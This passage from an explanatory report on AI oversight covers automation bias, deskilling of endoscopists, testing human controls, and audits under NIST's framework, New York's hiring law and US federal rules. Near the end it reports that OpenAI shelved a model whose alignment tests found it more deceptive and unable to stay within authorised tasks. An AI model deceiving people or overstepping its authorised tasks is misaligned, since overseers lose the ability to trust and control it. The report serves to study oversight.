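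In most of these studies, the AI is wrong more often than it usually would be. The radiologists were given 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases, and the doctors three in six. No real patient would suffer if they made a mistake, either. People may be more careful when a patient's health depends on them, but they may also stop looking for errors that occur only once in 1,000 cases.

Similar problems seem to occur in real work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

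In nearly all the experiments, people reviewed one answer at a time. The senior nurse compared a weekly count with a threshold the hospital had set in advance, so the experiments provide little evidence about her job. She could do it well even if she were no better than the tool at judging individual patients.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

An overseer who relies on AI every day may become worse at the task. The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of how endoscopists perform without AI after a period of using it.

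The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Sánchez reports in his review that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

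If the endoscopists had lost skill, about six more patients in every 100 would have left with an undetected adenoma. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random and may not have been able to adjust fully for differences between the two groups. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. They counted the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

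| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they were using it. After the AI was gone, neither group did significantly worse than at the start. The inexperienced group had hardly improved either, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

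The Norwegian trial followed a plan set in advance and gives good reason to doubt that AI quickly makes endoscopists worse. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Each endoscopist also went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could have hidden an effect. An organisation that depends on its overseers' skill should therefore measure it by having them do some of the work without AI.

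### Conditions under which oversight helped

Human review has worked well when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the whole task. In a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, the AI marked a place on the image for a radiologist to examine and judge. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse.

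A full diagnosis is much harder to check than a screening result, because the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helped in screening but not in diagnosis because screening results are easier to check.

Dividing a decision into separate requirements may also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who reviewed requests for a court to rule against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. The AI did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people with its help caught most of its mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations but gained more from the correct ones. A reviewer who is weaker than the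 AI can therefore still add something, contrary to the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

Warnings about particular cases can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the lights made the difference. The lights combined ratings from three models from different families, so they could be green for a mistake that all three models made.

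### How to test a control

The bank can find out whether its employees are an effective control by testing them during their ordinary work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says the test should measure both how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they leave its correct output alone. An employee who refused every refund would catch every false claim, but would also refuse every customer who was owed money.

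Suppose the bank adds 200 false and 200 genuine claims to the queue for large refunds over three months. Employees know that the bank does this, but not which claims are tests. (The results are invented.)

| | Quiet days | Busy days |
|---|---|---|
| False claims refused | 92 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Genuine claims approved | 97 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

The same employees are a good control on quiet days but a poor one on busy days. A trial in a training room would probably have produced the quiet-day figures. The bank could hire more staff or limit the number of claims each employee decides in a day, then repeat the test. At four minutes each, the 400 claims take about 27 hours of work, which is little for a bank whose agent handles 50,000 claims a day.

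The bank should test the other controls in the same way. It can instruct the agent to pay a new account and check that the payment cannot go through. It can also send 200 faulty payments through both the filter and an employee. If the filter and the employee each miss 10% and their mistakes are independent, about two payments should get through, so ten would be strong evidence that they tend to miss the same ones. Finally, the bank can hold an unannounced drill and time how long the manager takes to pause the agent, which processes about 350 more claims for every ten minutes of delay.

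Staff may learn to recognise the test cases, so someone has to keep making new ones. Even then, an employee who refused every false claim in the trial might approve a new kind of fraud. If that happens, the agent's narrower permissions could limit what the thief gets.

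## Do the frameworks reduce harm, or mainly produce paperwork?

A bank can test how well a control works by running false claims through it, but it is harder to tell whether the framework that called for controls has prevented any harm. The AI RMF has been available since January 2023, and some employers and government agencies have had to follow binding rules for almost as long. Sceptics think this experience supports two complaints.

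### The sceptics' complaints

One complaint is that frameworks turn into rituals. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the classic case in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could seldom judge the teaching or the medicine, so they checked the organisation's own systems for controlling that work. Some organisations set up an office to satisfy the auditors and carried on as before. Others reshaped their work to make it easier to audit, even if that made it worse. Either way, an audit could produce a clean report that reassured people but contained little information.

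Kroll and colleagues, citing Power, describe much of the auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because people perform them without asking how they lead to safety. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, mention the danger of "discrimination-hacking", where an auditor uses their considerable freedom to pick the data or model that makes a tool look fairest. In Australia, a report covered by the news site Region (2026) recommended tightening the standard for government agencies' statements about their AI, so that agencies could no longer comply "formally" without providing meaningful information.

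The other complaint is that frameworks delay useful AI without any measured benefit. Suppose the hospital's ranking tool, combined with the nurses' own choices, finds three more patients a week who are about to return as emergencies. If approval takes 13 weeks, the nurses miss 39 patients they would otherwise have called. Those patients never appear in a report on AI incidents, so the hospital may think the delay did no harm.

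The US government partly shares this concern. OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, directs agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on interviews with technologists at eight agencies, found that a risk-averse culture slows adoption, as do staff shortages, procurement and funding problems, and public distrust. It doesn't estimate how much delay the safeguards cause. Agencies reported 69% more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, although clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the increase. The safeguards evidently did not stop adoption, but nobody knows how fast it would have been without them.

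### The defenders' reply

Defenders can argue that a framework makes neglect visible even if some compliance is ritual. If a form has a space for describing an appeal process, a journalist can see when an agency has left it empty.

A framework also gives staff grounds to object. The OpenAI testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o's sycophantic update had no failed test to support them. An engineer who can point to a failed test and a written rule is in a stronger position than one who can only describe her unease. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists NIST's suggestions for rules of this kind, which include recording which risks the organisation has accepted and decommissioning systems that exceed its risk tolerance. If the hospital adopted both, a manager who wanted to keep a failing tool would have to put that decision in writing.

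This reply is plausible, but it depends on somebody reading the record and being willing and able to act on it, which didn't happen with Silicon Valley Bank's stress test. The AI RMF doesn't require an organisation to publish anything, so outsiders may never see what the organisation neglected.

### What NIST has measured

*Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, leaves the question open and says that evaluations of the framework's effectiveness "will be part of future NIST activities". NIST said it would work with others on metrics and share the results, and it encouraged organisations to check for themselves whether the framework had helped.

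The chapter lists nine benefits that users can expect, including explicit procedures for deciding whether to deploy a system, better sharing of information and greater capacity for testing. All nine concern how an organisation works, and none is a reduction in injuries, wrongful refusals or any other harm. Neither NIST nor anyone else appears to have published an evaluation in the nearly four years since.

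Companies that sell compliance software and advice publish surveys of how many organisations have adopted the framework. These surveys are weak evidence because the sellers benefit from high figures, the respondents volunteer, and "we follow the AI RMF" can mean almost anything when the framework has no pass mark. Organisations can also adopt the framework widely and still do poor work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, reviewed 31 federal agencies' plans for complying with the earlier memo, M-24-10. Its *Federal agencies largely miss the mark on documenting AI compliance plans* identifies five themes, and the only positive one is that agencies had widely adopted the AI RMF.

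### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The most closely studied rule is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. Employers must have the tool independently audited for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

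The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

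Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no public collection of them. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

The low number doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law applies only when a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues, who found just 13 audit reports in an earlier study, called the result "null compliance". When an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or the law doesn't apply.

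The audits that exist are often hard to interpret:

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |

Missing data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 45/150 = 30% and the ratio 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 95/150 = 63% and the ratio about 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this rests on an extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when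 they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors gave invented applicants random scores, which would make almost any tool look fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) traces part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

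The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review that called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". A law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), gives the main findings. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

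These studies are strong evidence that the law produced few audits and that many of them were poor. They don't show whether hiring became fairer, because nobody compared hiring before and after the law. Some employers may have repaired or dropped a biased tool to avoid publishing a bad ratio, and the published audits would not reveal that. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

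### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. In the inventories for 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count by a small data site, found that agencies reported completed testing for only 45 of the 445 uses and an established way to appeal for only 16. About seven in ten entries had no information on either. An empty field doesn't prove that an agency did nothing, and many of the 445 systems were not yet in use.

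After the deadline, reporters from the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed record:

| Agency | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
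| NASA | Reported compliance, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update and gave no answer |

FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) July inventory with the previous version. DHS had filled in most of the safeguards for its high-impact uses. But its border agency had downgraded an app that travellers use to identify themselves, given no reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", a status that exempts it from most of the requirements, although the tool had been in operation since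 September 2025. DHS also raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

Both the federal and the New York rules are vulnerable to relabelling, because the organisation that would have to do the extra work decides whether the rules apply. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them on the grounds that they were not a "principal basis" for a decision, the test in M-25-21. FedScoop reported that the Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. In August the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)). Some of these judgements may be right, but a reviewer cannot tell whether a downgrade is right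 without a written reason for it.

Outside checks have also found gaps. In May, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that the department had missed the April deadline and had put implementation ahead of safeguards (FedManager, *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*). Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, describes a report that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses. A lack of resources is part of the problem. In October, an Agriculture official said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The same month, DHS adopted a policy that allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the policy, even a ban on a particular use (FedScoop, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

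Even a complete inventory may reveal little about safety. The Government Accountability Office found in February that DHS's inventory included the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the entries contain little about how well the immigration tools perform.

The federal record supports both sides to some extent. Agencies did much of the paperwork late and sometimes relabelled a system instead of examining it. But reporters could spot the erased safeguards only because the rules had required DHS to publish the earlier version.

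### Certified management systems in other industries

Researchers have measured the effects of older standards in other fields, where harm is easier to count. The closest to ISO/IEC 42001 is OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety that also combined policies, assigned roles and outside audits. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) estimates from US injury records that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

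The results for quality management are less clear. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. In both studies, companies chose whether to seek a certificate, so good management may explain some of the difference.

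The effect of a procedure can depend heavily on how people use it, as surgical checklists show. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist with training and support, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (Haynes et al., 2009). Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists, and nearly all said they had. Urbach et al. (2014) compared outcomes at 101 of those hospitals before and after adoption and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

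These studies are good evidence that management systems can do more than produce paperwork. They are weaker evidence about AI, because its harms can be harder to notice. A factory manager can recognise a crushed hand and knows roughly what causes it, but a business that a scoring program wrongly refuses may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

### Whether a result ever changed a decision

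Until someone measures harm, an outsider can make a simpler check by asking the organisation to list each occasion when a test, audit or monitoring result led it to delay, change, restrict or withdraw a system. A good answer includes the result, the original plan and what the organisation did instead.

Suppose a company has reviewed 40 systems and approved them all unchanged. If one system in ten has a fault serious enough to need a change, the chance that none of the 40 has one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Either the company's systems are unusually good, or its reviewers miss faults, or nobody acts on what they find. The hospital did act on the statistician's results, by reserving 15 calls a week for newly ill patients. Homeland Security's record is ambiguous. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond, after seven years of use, but didn't say whether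 a test had prompted this.

A framework that never changes a decision about a system can hardly make that system safer. But changed decisions are imperfect evidence that a framework reduces harm, because an organisation could pad its record with trivial changes, and a changed decision isn't always a better one.

The same test applies to AI developers' safety policies. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The result clearly changed an expensive decision, but this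 is a single case in which OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests, and outsiders can't see how often a poor result changed nothing. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. That may be true, but the response to a bad result used to be set in advance and now depends more on the judgement of managers under commercial pressure.

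Anthropic has since slowed down without such a commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, so it shows the company is willing to wait, but not that a particular result made it wait.

### A study that could settle the matter

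The best evidence would come from organisations that adopt a framework at different times. Suppose half the hospitals in a group adopt the AI RMF in 2027 and the rest in 2029. Researchers could compare how harm from AI changes in the two halves during 2027 and 2028. Better models would affect both, so a larger fall in harm among the early adopters would be evidence that the framework helped.

The number of incident reports would be a poor measure of harm, because a framework that works should also lead staff to notice and report a larger share of incidents. If harmful errors at a hospital fell by 20%, from 100 a year to 80, but the share that staff reported rose from 30% to 60%, the number of reports would rise by 60%, from 30 to 48.

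Serious harm is also rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, the study would need about 350 incidents among the later adopters. If each hospital had one incident a year, that would take 350 hospitals in each group for a year, or 175 for two years. The researchers would have to decide what counts as adoption, because a hospital might sign a policy in January and not test a system until October, or not test one at all.

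Hospitals that adopt a framework early may already be more careful than others, so a better safety record might not be due to the framework. The EU AI Act will make adoption less voluntary, and its duties will apply to AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products. Comparing the two groups during that gap would be difficult because they are different kinds of system and eight months is a short time in which to find a difference.

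Choosing the order at random would solve this problem. California's workplace safety regulator did something similar when it picked some companies in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that injuries fell by 9.4% at those companies compared with similar eligible companies that the regulator didn't pick.

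The US government could do something similar with its high-impact systems by having outside reviewers check a random half of them first. A separate team would then examine a random sample of decisions from every system, reviewed or not, and count the harmful errors. The count wouldn't depend on incident reports, and because errors are more common than serious injuries, the study could be smaller than one that counted injuries. But it would cost much more than filling in an inventory, and agencies such as ICE would have to let outsiders examine individual decisions.
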